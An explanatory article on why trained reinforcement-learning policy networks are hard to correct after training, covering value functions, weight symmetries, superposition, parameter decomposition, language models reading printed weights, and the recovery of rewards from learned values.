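# Why trained reinforcement learning policies are hard to edit, and how they are corrected

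## Value tables, value networks and what it means to edit a policy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent takes an action, receives a number that scores the result, and gradually comes to favour actions that bring higher scores. Researchers have applied the method to backgammon, Go, robot control and energy storage. In large problems the agent usually stores what it has learned in a neural network, a formula with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers. If a trained agent does one thing wrong, its network has no faulty line for a programmer to find and rewrite, as there would be in ordinary software. The ways of correcting a network differ a good deal in effort and reliability.

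### States, rewards and values

A state is the situation the agent is in at a given step, for example the position of the pieces on a board. An action is a move the agent can make in that state. After each action, the environment enters a new state and the agent receives a reward, r, a single number. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state, and correcting the agent means changing its policy.

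Training tries to maximise the sum of all future rewards, and it counts later rewards for less. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less:

r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that comes ten steps after the first counts as 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35.

Two functions describe how good a situation is. V(s) is the discounted sum that the agent can expect, on average, from state s onward if it follows its policy. Q(s, a) is the same sum if the agent first takes action a in state s and follows its policy after that. For the best possible policy, the Bellman equation (after the mathematician Richard Bellman) ties each Q to the ones that come next:

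Q(s, a) = average of [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in it. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. If an action brings a reward of 1 and leads to a state whose best action has a value of 10, then with γ = 0.9 the action has a value of 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10.

An agent that has Q can act without further planning by taking the action with the highest Q in each state. This rule is called the greedy policy. An edit to the values changes the agent's behaviour only in states where it changes which action has the highest value. Adding five to the value of every action in a state, for example, has no effect on behaviour.

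### From a table to a network

The simplest way to store Q is in a table with one row per state and one column per action. In Q-learning, the standard method, the agent moves one entry part of the way, say a tenth, towards r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) after each step. With learning switched off, that entry affects behaviour only in its own state.

Tables are impractical even for Atari games. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) trained agents on four of these games, and each agent observed the console's 128 bytes of memory. A byte has 256 possible values, so the memory has 256¹²⁸ possible contents, or about 10³⁰⁸. Most of these never occur in play, but a table would need a row for each one that does and a column for each of the 18 joystick actions. Filling the rows would be even harder, because each agent trained for 10 million steps and so can't have met more than about 10 million different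 states. The table would have no useful values for a state that first appeared after training.

Kundu trained networks with 13,586 weights each, enough to average 27.5 points at Breakout, where random play averages 1.45. Such a network is a function approximator, which means it computes its output from the state, using the same weights for every state. It can therefore act sensibly in a state it has never met, but it has no table row for each state that someone could edit.

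The network computes intermediate quantities, called hidden units, between its input and output. A hidden unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant (the bias) and passes the total z through a nonlinear function. The most common choice is max(0, z), which turns negative totals into 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. Without a nonlinear function, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single linear formula. A unit's value for a particular input is its activation, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. Kundu's Atari networks have two layers of 64 hidden units and use tanh, a smooth S-shaped curve, instead of max(0, z). Each byte of memory has 64 weights in the first layer, one for each unit.

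Training sets the weights by gradient updates. The weights start out random. The training program runs the network on some states and measures how far the output is from a target. For each weight it then works out the derivative, meaning how much the error would grow if that weight rose slightly, and it moves every weight a small step in the direction that shrinks the error:

new weight = old weight − step size × derivative of the error

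The program repeats this throughout training. A finished weight is the sum of a very large number of small adjustments from many different states, and no person chose its value.

### Networks that output values and networks that output actions

Some networks take the state as input and output a Q-value for each action, and the agent chooses the action with the largest value. As with a table, the target in the gradient update is the right-hand side of the Bellman equation.

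Other networks output the action directly. Such a policy network produces one score per action, and a fixed formula turns the scores into probabilities. Training raises the scores of actions that led to more reward than expected and lowers the scores of the rest. Many methods get the expected reward from a second network, the critic, which is trained alongside the policy network, or actor, to estimate V. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the method Kundu used, works this way.

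This difference is of limited help to anyone correcting a trained agent. The critic is used only during training, so editing it afterwards does not change the agent's behaviour, and Kundu never saved it. The actor's scores are not estimates of reward. A value network's outputs do have a stated meaning, but they come from shared weights, as the actor's scores do, so changing one weight in either network can affect its output for any state.

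### A corridor with five states

A very small example is enough to show the difficulty. An agent stands in a corridor with five positions, x = 0 to 4, and it can step left or right. A step into the wall at either end leaves it where it is. Its network has two hidden units:

h1 = max(0, x − 1)

h2 = max(0, 3 − x)

and one output, the preference for going right:

g(x) = 0.1·h1 + 0.1·h2 + 0.2

The agent goes right when g is positive and left when g is negative. In a value network, g would be Q for right minus Q for left. In a policy network, it would be the same subtraction applied to the scores for the two actions.

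| x | h1 | h2 | g(x) | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 0.5 | right |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.4 | right |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | right |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 0.4 | right |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0.5 | right |

The network consists of seven numbers: an input weight, a bias and an output weight for each hidden unit, plus the output bias of 0.2. A table for five states would need no more numbers than this, but the same seven would also work for a corridor with a thousand positions.

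Now suppose the agent's owner wants one correction: go left at x = 1, and change nothing else.

If the agent kept its five preferences in a table, the owner could simply replace the 0.4 at x = 1 with, say, −0.1. A table of Q values would also need only one change, lowering the entry for "right" at x = 1 below the entry for "left". The network doesn't store the 0.4 but computes it as 0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.2, and every number in that sum has other uses. Lowering the output weight of h2 by 0.01 lowers g(1) by 0.02, but h2 is also active at x = 0 and x = 2, so the preference falls there as well. This effect is called interference.

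An agent that keeps learning from the old reward may undo an edit to its table. Each time it tries "right" at x = 1, Q-learning moves the edited entry part of the way back to the old target. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a fixed target, 22 tries remove about 90% of the edit. A greedy agent would not try "right" there, since it now goes left, but agents that are still learning occasionally explore other actions. The edit is permanent only if learning has stopped or the reward has been changed to agree with it.

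Even a perfect edit to one state can change the agent's whole path. Before the correction, an agent that started at x = 0 walked to the right-hand end. Now it steps right to x = 1, steps left to x = 0, and repeats this forever, although the policy has changed only at x = 1. The person who requested the correction may have wanted this, perhaps because there is now a hole at x = 2, or may not have thought of it. Reading the edited entry would not reveal the loop, but a closed-loop test would, because in such a test the agent's own actions determine which states it reaches next.

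Another way to correct the agent's behavior is to leave the network unchanged and put a line of ordinary code in front of it, such as "if x = 1, go left". In the corridor this works as well as editing the table entry, because the condition is easy to write. In an Atari game, "the ball is about to pass the paddle on the left" has to be written as a condition on 128 bytes of memory, and for an agent that sees through a camera, as a condition on pixels. A table of Atari states would have the same problem, since a fault that a player can describe in one sentence may cover millions of rows.

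### What a good correction has to do

Post-hoc correction means any change someone makes to an agent's behaviour after training. Retraining includes changing the reward and training again, or continuing to train from the existing weights. An activation edit changes the values of hidden units while the network runs, without changing the weights. A direct edit changes the weights without further training.

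In *Overcoming the Practical Challenges of Reinforcement Learning*, a lecture for the software company MathWorks, Douglas (2019) described a policy for a two-legged robot that is nearly right but consists of perhaps hundreds of thousands of weights and biases. "Which weight or bias do you change?" he asked. In a conventional controller, the engineer can often trace a setting to the length of a limb or a constant of the motor, and adjust it when the machine changes. With a trained network, Douglas said, the engineer has to redesign and train again, which fairly described practice in 2019. He also asked how anyone knows that the result will work. A network that has learned to bring a motor from 0 to 100 revolutions per minute may fail at 0 to 150, even if the motor's own behavior is perfectly regular.

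In November 2026, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh et al., 2026) reopened the question of direct editing. In it, a language model repaired a failing car-driving policy by rewriting some of the policy's weights. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, judged the result solidly measured but limited to one task and one edit. The question is not settled, since a midsize open model repaired only 4 of 18 altered policy networks in *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space* (Crayton, 2026).

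Whatever the method, a good correction has to meet four requirements:

- It fixes the fault. In the corridor, g(1) must fall below zero.
- It leaves other behaviour alone. At x = 0, 2, 3 and 4 the agent must still go right. Any change in behaviour that the owner did not intend is a side effect.
- It holds in new situations. The network also accepts x = 1.1, a position the owner never mentioned. If going right is wrong at 1, it is probably wrong at 1.1 too, and a correction that works only at the exact point of complaint is not worth much on a real machine.
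- Someone can check it. Five evaluations of g settle the matter in the corridor. With 10³⁰⁸ possible inputs nobody can try them all, so the evidence has to come from samples, and preferably from held-out seeds: random starting conditions that nobody used while making the correction.

The second and third requirements are in tension. A network that generalises well will extend a fix from x = 1 to x = 1.1, but because the same weights are shared across inputs, the fix may also spread to x = 2, where it is unwanted. How far the correction should extend depends on what the owner intended, and no formula can determine that.

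*Can LLMs Debug Robots by Editing Their Weights?* (2026) tests for all four in a robot that already had the skills it needed but failed on some wordings of its instructions. The edit changed 65 rows of the embedding, the part of the network most like a table because it stores one row of numbers for each word or piece of a word. On affected instructions held out for the test, success rose from 74.3% to 87.5%. On 430 unaffected instructions, no outcomes changed. This is good evidence against side effects, but if the trials are independent, it is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.7%. Twelve of thirteen searches for edits to fix other kinds of failure ended with the proposed edit rejected by the same checks, and the one edit that survived failed the confirming test.

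## What a single weight stands for

Each row edited in that robot belongs to a known word or piece of a word. Most weights in a policy network have no such label, and nobody can look up what a weight of 0.1 means, for two reasons. Many different lists of weights produce exactly the same behaviour, and each fact about the task involves many weights that are also involved in many other facts. These reasons do not show that a network is unreadable.

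### One policy, many lists of weights

In the corridor network, the unit h1 = max(0, x − 1) has an output weight of 0.1. Suppose someone multiplies the unit's input weight and bias by 10 and divides its output weight by 10:

h1 = max(0, 10x − 10)

g(x) = 0.01·h1 + 0.1·h2 + 0.2

At x = 4 the unit's activation is now 30 instead of 3, and its output weight is 0.01 instead of 0.1, so their product is still 0.3. The two versions agree at every other position too, so the agent behaves identically. Using the output weight to measure how much the unit matters would therefore give two different answers for the same policy.

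The trick works because max(0, s·z) equals s·max(0, z) for any positive s. Cha, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Function-Preserving Audits of Visual Weight Readers*, give the general rule for a unit with input weights w, bias b and output weight v:

(w, b, v) → (s·w, s·b, v/s), for any s > 0

Each unit can have its own s, so by itself the size of an output weight carries no information.

The order of the units is also arbitrary. If h1 and h2 swap places along with their weights, the sum g(x) stays the same, but the first output weight in the file now belongs to the other unit. The 64 units in one hidden layer of Kundu's Atari networks can be arranged in 64! orders, or about 10⁸⁹, and the two layers together allow about 10¹⁷⁸. A weight's position, such as thirtieth in the second row, therefore doesn't correspond to anything in the game.

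Those networks use tanh, which does not allow rescaling because tanh(10z) is not 10·tanh(z). But tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), so reversing the sign of a unit's bias and of every weight into and out of the unit does not change the function, which means that even the sign of a single weight is a matter of chance.

Some quantities are the same in both versions of the corridor network. In each, h1 switches on at x = 1 and then adds 0.1 to g with each step to the right. The switching point is the bias divided by the input weight, with the sign reversed. The slope is the input weight times the output weight, which is 1 × 0.1 in one version and 10 × 0.01 in the other. These two numbers describe what the unit does, and calculating either one requires at least two weights.

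### Many facts in few units

The second premise came up earlier in the corridor example, where changing the output weight of h2 shifted the preference at three positions. There is much more sharing in Kundu's Breakout network, where one byte of memory holds the ball's horizontal position and every first-layer unit combines that byte's contribution with those of 127 others.

Training can pack facts together even more tightly. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to compress several quantities, called features, into a smaller number of hidden units and then reconstruct them. With five features and two hidden units, the networks kept two features and dropped three when the features were present most of the time. When each feature was usually absent, the networks kept all five, an arrangement called superposition.

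Its geometry is simple enough to work out by hand. The two activations are the coordinates of a point on a flat sheet. Each feature pushes the point in its own direction, and the feature's two weights are the horizontal and vertical parts of that direction. Five directions cannot all be at right angles on a sheet, so the network spaces them 72° apart, like the corners of a pentagon. It recovers a feature by measuring how far the point lies along that feature's direction. Suppose only feature 1 is present, with size 1. Then the measurement is 1 for feature 1, about 0.31 for each of its two neighbours and about −0.81 for the other two. A bias of −0.31 followed by max(0, z) turns all four false readings into 0. (Feature 1 itself drops to 0.69, but slightly longer directions make up for that.)

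The scheme can fail when two features occur together. If features 1 and 3 are both present, feature 2 lies between them and gets 0.31 from each. The bias removes only half of that total, so feature 2 still reads 0.31. Features 1 and 3 reduce each other's values, and both end up at 0. The output therefore contains feature 2, which was absent, and omits the two features that were present. Packing features this way is worthwhile only if they rarely occur together.

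The individual weights mean even less here than in the corridor. The toy network's two hidden units have no nonlinear function, so rotating the whole pentagon by any angle doesn't change the output. Rotation can give any one of the ten weights any value from −1 to 1. Only the angles between the directions matter. The toy model shows that training can produce superposition, but not how much a particular policy contains.

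### Splitting the weights into working parts

Both premises are about individual weights. They don't settle whether some combinations of weights have a stable meaning, as the switching point of h1 does, or whether anyone can find such combinations in a large network.

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq et al., 2025) proposed parameter decomposition, which splits a network's parameters into components that add up to the original. Each component should be as simple as possible, and as few as possible should be active on any one input. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) applied a later version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), to a complete language model, though a small one with 67 million parameters.

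The pieces in VPD are rank-one matrices. Such a matrix measures its input along one direction and writes the result along another, so each piece has one thing it reads and one thing it writes. Training then does five things at once:

1. It expresses each weight matrix as a sum of many pieces plus a remainder. The sum always equals the original matrix exactly, and a penalty keeps the remainder small.
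2. It trains a second network to score, for every input, how much the model needs each piece, from 0 to 1. Another penalty pushes the scores down.
3. It shrinks low-scoring pieces and compares the model's output with the original output. A piece that scores 0 should be removable completely, partly or not at all, in any combination with other such pieces.
4. It picks some of these removals at random and searches for others that do as much damage as possible, then adjusts the pieces and scores to withstand them. This search is the "adversarial" part.
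5. It penalises pieces that the model needs on many inputs, so that a piece with two unrelated jobs tends to split in two.

The words "in any combination" matter because two pieces may cancel each other out, so that removing both changes nothing but removing only one spoils the output. A test that removed every low-scoring piece together would treat both as unnecessary, but VPD counts them as needed.

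The 24 weight matrices had room for 38,912 pieces, of which the model used about 10,000. At any one position in a text, it needed an average of 205, or about 2% of those in use. Many had a recognisable function. One responded to the word "it", and a pair of others directed the model's attention to the previous word. That pair extended across several attention heads, the blocks into which the designers had divided the layer. The working parts therefore did not match the parts in the architecture diagram, let alone single weights.

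The decomposition is far from complete. The original model's average prediction error (its cross-entropy loss) was 2.71. With all the pieces but not the remainder, the error was 2.72. With only the pieces that scored above zero, it rose to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The adversarial search also found much worse combinations when Bushnaq and colleagues ran it longer. The divergence from the original predictions rose from 0.8 after 20 steps to 25 after 160. The model evidently depends on some of the pieces that VPD marks as unnecessary, at least in combination, although Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that a faithful decomposition should withstand every such attack.

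A more practical test of the pieces is to use them to change the model. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* describes a piece that recognises the eyes of emoticons, such as the colon in ":(". The researchers rewrote its output to point towards the letter "o", without any training, and the model then predicted a surprised face for every emoticon. The side effects were about as small as those of ordinary fine-tuning, although Goodfire says a performance gap remains. This was the first editing method the team tried.

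*Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, from a hackathon at the company, describes a second test on the same model, an attempt to destroy its German while sparing its English. The first attempt rescaled 16 pieces and often ruined French, Spanish and Italian too. Most of the 16 had labels about foreign languages in general, and only one label mentioned German alone. Adjusting only the strength of that piece, a single number, reduced the model's German to chance after about 4 German tokens of training data, with little harm to English. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that adds small new matrices to the weights, needed 32 tokens for the same result. This comparison understates how much German text the single-number method needs, since the decomposition had already used plenty of it to find the piece.

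Performance in French and Spanish barely changed, but performance in Italian got worse. A closer look suggested that the piece labeled German was not purely German. Anyone who relies on labels to choose what to edit can make this mistake, which was found here only because the evaluation happened to include Italian.

These results are good evidence against the claim that trained weights are too tangled to understand, but they are less useful for fixing a faulty robot. Both edits were to a language model, whose behaviour is easy to sample on any text, rather than to a policy whose actions determine its next inputs. The method should in principle work on such a policy too, since it needs only weight matrices and inputs.

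### Reading a policy from its printed weights

Kundu ran a much cruder test on actual policies. He printed the weights of four Atari networks as text, one line per byte of memory, and asked Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, which game each network had learned. The prompt described the inputs and the 18 actions and allowed "untrained" as an answer, but it did not list any games. Claude had no tools, so it could not run the networks in software.

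| Game | Original weights | Hidden units reordered |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 5 of 5 | 2 of 2 |
| Freeway | 5 of 5 | 2 of 2 |
| Breakout | 4 of 5 | 2 of 2 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 0 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| All | 14 of 20 | 6 of 8 |

Takehi and colleagues reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded on four games out of four, with one attempt at each. Unlike bytes of memory, the inputs to their networks were laid out like the game board, so a reader could see where on the board the large weights were.

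Claude's correct answers drew on the output layer and on a few bytes that had much larger weights than the rest. In Freeway, where the player moves a chicken up across a road, every action that includes "up" had a positive bias. In the Breakout network, the bytes with large weights included 99 and 101, which hold the ball's coordinates according to published maps of Atari memory. Claude remembered those maps, and 18 of the 30 responses in the experiment openly relied on a remembered layout. With Ms. Pac-Man, Claude also picked out the bytes with the largest weights, but it knew no map that fitted them, and its guesses included Breakout and Montezuma's Revenge. According to Kundu, Claude found the influential bytes by reading the network but named them from memory. For a policy that runs on a custom machine with no published map, results should be closer to those for Ms. Pac-Man than to those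 for Pong.

Claude did read the overall size of a byte's row, which is the square root of the sum of its 64 squared weights. Reordering the hidden units or flipping their signs does not change this size. The reordered copies were therefore hardly a test, since each row contained the same 64 numbers in a different order. Kundu himself calls this control close to trivial for a reader that works row by row. He suggests a stronger control that would shuffle the memory bytes themselves and tell the reader that they had been shuffled.

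Even the size of a row's weights has to be interpreted in light of the input's range. In a network for MountainCar, a standard exercise in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, one input had weights of up to 17, while no other weight exceeded 0.8. That input was the car's velocity, which stays between −0.07 and 0.07, so the network needs large weights for it to have any effect. Claude worked this out in two of its five attempts and named the task correctly.

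Those two were exceptions. Kundu had trained networks for four classic control tasks and padded them with unused inputs and actions so that their shape would not reveal the task. The first padding produced 8 inputs and 4 actions, which by an oversight matched LunarLander, one of the four tasks. Claude answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 attempts, including those on reordered copies. Its score of 7 out of 20 on the original weights therefore includes five correct answers that came from this default guess. The second padding, with 10 inputs and 5 actions, matched a more obscure benchmark. Claude named that benchmark in 21 of 28 attempts and scored 6 out of 20.

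The weights did contain the information, however, and Claude failed mostly because of what it looked for. In the second version, Claude was right in all seven responses that mentioned padding or unused inputs and wrong in the other 21. One of the correct responses reasoned that the weights on an input that is always zero never receive a gradient update, so they must still have their random starting values. That test showed six inputs in use, which pointed to Acrobot, a task about swinging up a jointed pendulum.

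Kundu also included ten untrained networks as controls, to test whether Claude would name a task for any list of numbers. Claude correctly identified all ten as untrained across the Atari, classic control and image-generation experiments. This makes the Atari result more credible, but the test is fairly easy because an untrained network has visible signs, such as biases of exactly zero or weights that all lie within the limits of a standard random initialisation. A network trained on random rewards would be a harder control, because it would have lost those signs without learning any game.

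### Orbit audits

Cha and colleagues' orbit audit is a stricter version of the reordering test. A network's orbit is the set of weight lists that can be produced by a given group of transformations that don't change the network's function, such as all reorderings and rescalings. The audit gives a reader two lists from the same orbit and compares its answers, which should match if the reader has understood the function.

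Each network in the test encodes a picture. It takes a position as input and outputs the brightness there. One reader, a simple statistical model that used summary statistics of the weights, identified the correct shape out of six for 96.7% of 120 networks. On reordered and rescaled networks, its accuracy fell to 24.2%, when guessing would give about 17%. A second reader, designed to ignore the order of the units, still fell from 96.7% to 20.0%, so most of its drop came from the rescaling.

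Cha and colleagues fixed this by rescaling every unit to a standard size before passing it to the statistical model, and accuracy was then 97.5% on both versions. Another method ran each network at 81 positions, used the outputs instead of the weights, and scored 100% every time. Rescaling and reordering can therefore seriously mislead a method that doesn't account for them, but a few lines of code can remove them.

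The audit was inconclusive for language models. Cha and colleagues gave two models, Astra and Sol, the printed weights of 60 shape networks, three times in their original form and three times transformed. Astra's accuracy fell from 88.3% on the original weights to 81.1% on the transformed ones, and Sol's fell from 86.7% to 79.4%. But when given the same weights twice, Astra also changed its answer in 13.3% of pairs and Sol in 16.7%. With this much variation between repeats, the test for a change in their pattern of answers did not reach significance.

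*Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) avoids the difficulty by using a model checker that calculates the probability of each outcome from the actions a policy selects. The result is therefore the same for every list of weights in the orbit.

Kumar and Najan (2026) argue in *When Can a Rewiring Control Test LLM Weight Readers?* that passing an orbit audit would still not prove much. A reader might recognise a statistical fingerprint of trained weights that survives reordering, and so give the same correct answer twice without working out what the network does. To test for this, they shuffle the last layer's weights among the hidden units and leave the units where they are, which changes the function but keeps the same numbers in each layer. (In the corridor this would do nothing, because both output weights are 0.1.) A reader that computes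 the function from the weights should then give the new answer, while one that relies on fingerprints within the layers should repeat the old one.

This test could not settle the matter in any of the naturally trained networks that Kumar and Najan tried, mainly because they found no fingerprint that worked well enough to be a rival explanation. So they built 24 tiny networks with a deliberate shortcut. On inputs where the new and old answers differed, Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model, gave the new answer 90.6% of the time and the old answer 1.0% of the time. The result held on 24 fresh networks, and a second model, from DeepSeek, also followed the new function. When Kumar and Najan turned off Qwen's step-by-step reasoning, they found no evidence that it used the weights.

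A language model can read a very small network in full, apparently by doing the arithmetic. This gives it the network's output for a given input, such as g(1) = 0.4 in the corridor. Running the network gives the same number with far less computation, and neither method identifies a weight that could be changed to lower g(1) without affecting g(0) and g(2).

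## Whether rewards can be recovered from learned values

Running a value network shows the value it assigns to an action, but not which rewards make up that value. This matters because a faulty agent may have learned from the wrong reward, or may have misjudged a situation despite learning from the right one, and these faults need different corrections.

Q(s, a) combines the reward for an action, the environment's response to it and the agent's later choices into a single number, with no separate component for the goal. In the five-position corridor from earlier, now with exact values in a table, the agent earns 1 for every step that ends at x = 4, including a step into the wall there, and 0 for every other step. With γ = 0.9, staying at the right-hand end is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10. Going right is worth 10 at x = 4, 10 at x = 3 and 9 at x = 2. The step from x = 2 earns nothing, but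 its value is almost as high as the other two because it leads towards the reward.

### Working backwards from Q

Rearranging the Bellman equation isolates the reward:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ·E[V(s′)]

Here E[V(s′)] is the average value of the next state, and for a greedy agent V(s′) is the highest Q in that state. For the step right from x = 3, Q = 10 and V(s′) = 10, so the formula correctly gives r = 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 1. For the step right from x = 2, it correctly gives r = 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0.

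To recover rewards from Q, the editor needs to know γ, a training setting that is not stored in the weights, and the dynamics (which states can follow the action, and how often). Q must also satisfy the Bellman equation, which trained networks do only approximately. Suppose the network's value for x = 4 is 10.5, which is 5% too high. The recovered reward for the step from x = 3 is then 10 − 0.9 × 10.5 = 0.55 instead of 1, an error of 45%. The error grows because the reward is a small difference between two large numbers, and the problem gets worse as γ approaches 1. With γ = 0.99, the same corridor has values of 100 at its right-hand end, and a 5% error turns the reward of 1 into a penalty of 3.95.

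Errors do much less harm when Q and V(s′) are off by similar amounts, because they largely cancel. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) shows that the Bellman error, the difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation, equals the error in the current value minus γ times the average error in the next one. This is also the error in the recovered reward. With γ = 0.9, if Q and V(s′) are both 5% too high, the recovered reward is 10.5 − 9.45 = 1.05 instead of 1. A network that overestimates every value by 1 gets every reward wrong by only 0.1.

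More accurate values do not always give more accurate rewards. Fujimoto and colleagues compared methods of training value networks on a million transitions. One method minimised the Bellman error directly. It achieved a lower Bellman error than fitted Q-evaluation, a standard alternative, but its values were less accurate. An editor who inverted both networks would therefore recover more accurate rewards from the network whose values were less accurate.

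### Where the errors come from

One cause is the maximum in the Bellman equation. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) considers a state where all actions are equally good but the estimates contain random errors. Suppose two actions are each worth 10, and each estimate is equally likely to be 9.5 or 10.5. The larger estimate is 10.5 three times out of four, so the maximum averages 10.25. Training uses this inflated number in the target for the preceding state, so the error spreads to earlier states.

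An agent that is still exploring will eventually try an overvalued action and correct the estimate, but this hardly ever happens in states it rarely visits. The problem is worst in offline training, where the agent learns from a fixed dataset. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the maximum can then select an action that nobody took in that state, so the data cannot correct its value.

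According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), a network can reach a training loss near zero while its values are badly wrong over the state space as a whole. The survey also covers an experiment with DQN, a form of Q-learning that uses a neural network, on 57 Atari games. In most training runs, the value estimates at some point jumped by more than 10% and then recovered.

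Fujimoto and colleagues use a very small example to show what missing data can do. Every reward is zero, and the data contain a single step, from state A to state B. If the network gives A its correct value of 0 but gives B a value of −10, then with γ = 0.9 the recovered reward for the step is 9 instead of 0. If it gives A a value of 9 and B a value of 10, the recovered reward is correctly 0, even though both values are wrong. An editor who checks recovered rewards against the recorded ones would find the error in the first case but not the second.

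### Different rewards, same policy

Even with no errors at all, an agent's behaviour does not reveal its reward. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that a whole family of changes to the reward leaves the best policy as it was. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and add this to the reward for every step:

F = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

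Adding F is called potential-based shaping. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides, gives a short proof. Start with the Bellman equation for the original reward:

Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ·max Q(s′, a′) ]

Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add γ·Φ(s′) outside the maximum and subtract it inside:

Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ r + γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ·max( Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′) ) ]

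This is the Bellman equation for the reward r + F, with Q − Φ in place of Q. The equation has only one solution when γ is below 1, so the new Q must be Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Φ(s) is the same for every action in a state, so the best action doesn't change.

In the corridor, let Φ(s) be the original V(s). The shaped reward is then very different from the original:

| x | Original reward, right | Original reward, left | Shaped reward, right | Shaped reward, left |
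|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.73 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.54 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.71 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1.90 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1.00 |

An observer would probably describe the original reward as "get to the right-hand end" and the shaped one as "never step left", but an agent trained successfully on either would walk to the right-hand end and stay there.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that shaping is the only change, apart from multiplying the reward by a positive number, that is safe in every environment. In a particular environment, many other changes are safe too. For example, the corridor agent would behave the same if the end gave a reward of 1 for some steps and 2 for others.

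### What each kind of evidence determines

A greedy policy shows only which action is best in each state. Many agents are instead trained to choose each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/λ), where the temperature λ controls how random the choice is. The probabilities in such a soft policy also show how far apart the actions' values are.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how much more. Let π(a|s) be the probability of action a in state s, and let v be any function that assigns a number to each state. Then the reward

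r(s, a) = λ·log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ·E[v(s′)]

produces exactly the policy π, and v is its value function. Since v can be anything, the policy alone gives no information about how good a state is. Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. The corridor has ten rewards, two for each position, but a policy supplies only five independent numbers, because the two probabilities at each position add up to 1. Five unknowns are left over, one per state.

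A second policy can remove most of this freedom. Cao and colleagues proved that soft policies from two agents with the same reward but different discount factors, or sufficiently different environments, determine the reward up to an added constant. They warn that estimation errors can still make the recovered reward inaccurate if the two settings are too similar. An editor would also have to train the second agent on the same reward, and someone who can do that usually has the reward function already. Moving the finished agent to a new environment does not replace this training, because its policy is no longer the best one there.

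Recovering the rewards also requires knowing the temperature. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that choices determine only the ratio of reward to temperature. An agent that acts almost at random may have small rewards or a high temperature.

The table assumes that the editor knows γ and the dynamics and that the reward depends only on the state and the action.

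| Known exactly | What it determines about the reward |
|---|---|
| A greedy policy | Which actions must come out best |
| A soft policy and its temperature | The reward, up to shaping |
| Soft policies for one reward in two sufficiently different settings | The reward, up to an added constant |
| Q | The reward itself |

A value network is therefore a better source of rewards than a policy network. Kundu's Atari agents were saved without their critics, so at best the policy rows of the table apply to them.

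*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) qualifies the last row. If the reward may also depend on the next state, Q determines only its average over the states that can follow. In the corridor, Q gives a reward of 1 for going right at x = 3, but it doesn't determine whether the agent earns this for choosing "right" or for arriving at x = 4, because choosing "right" there always leads to x = 4. If someone rewires the controls so that "right" moves the agent left, the best action differs between the two cases. Skalse and colleagues proved that, wherever the dynamics have changed, a next-state-dependent reward recovered from the old Q could take any value.

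### Recovering rewards in practice

Researchers have nevertheless recovered useful rewards. In Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, the method is inverse soft Q-learning, which trains a Q network to imitate an expert's recorded behaviour and then computes the reward from it. The formula is the inversion above, with the maximum over actions replaced by a smooth version:

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a)

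This V is correct for a soft policy with a temperature of 1. Garg and colleagues proved that, for a fixed policy, rewards and Q-functions correspond one-to-one.

Their result is consistent with the one by Cao and colleagues, because the expert's behaviour is still compatible with many rewards and the training objective includes a penalty that selects one of them, for example by favouring small rewards. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the recovered rewards had a correlation of 0.99 with the true ones. This is strong evidence that the method can work, although correlation is unaffected by overall scaling or a constant shift. The method also trains its own Q network so that rewards can be recovered from it, which is easier than inverting a network that someone else trained for another purpose. Garg and colleagues caution that the recovered rewards depend on the environment's dynamics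 and don't transfer readily to a new environment.

Newer methods handle the unknown number per state differently. *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* (2026) does not determine it. The method ranks the actions within a state exactly if its assumptions hold, but it cannot compare one state with another. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) uses states in which the episode is over as a reference point for the other values, because their value must be zero. The method then trains a reward network on Q − γ·V(s′), but first clips and rescales these differences to keep training stable.

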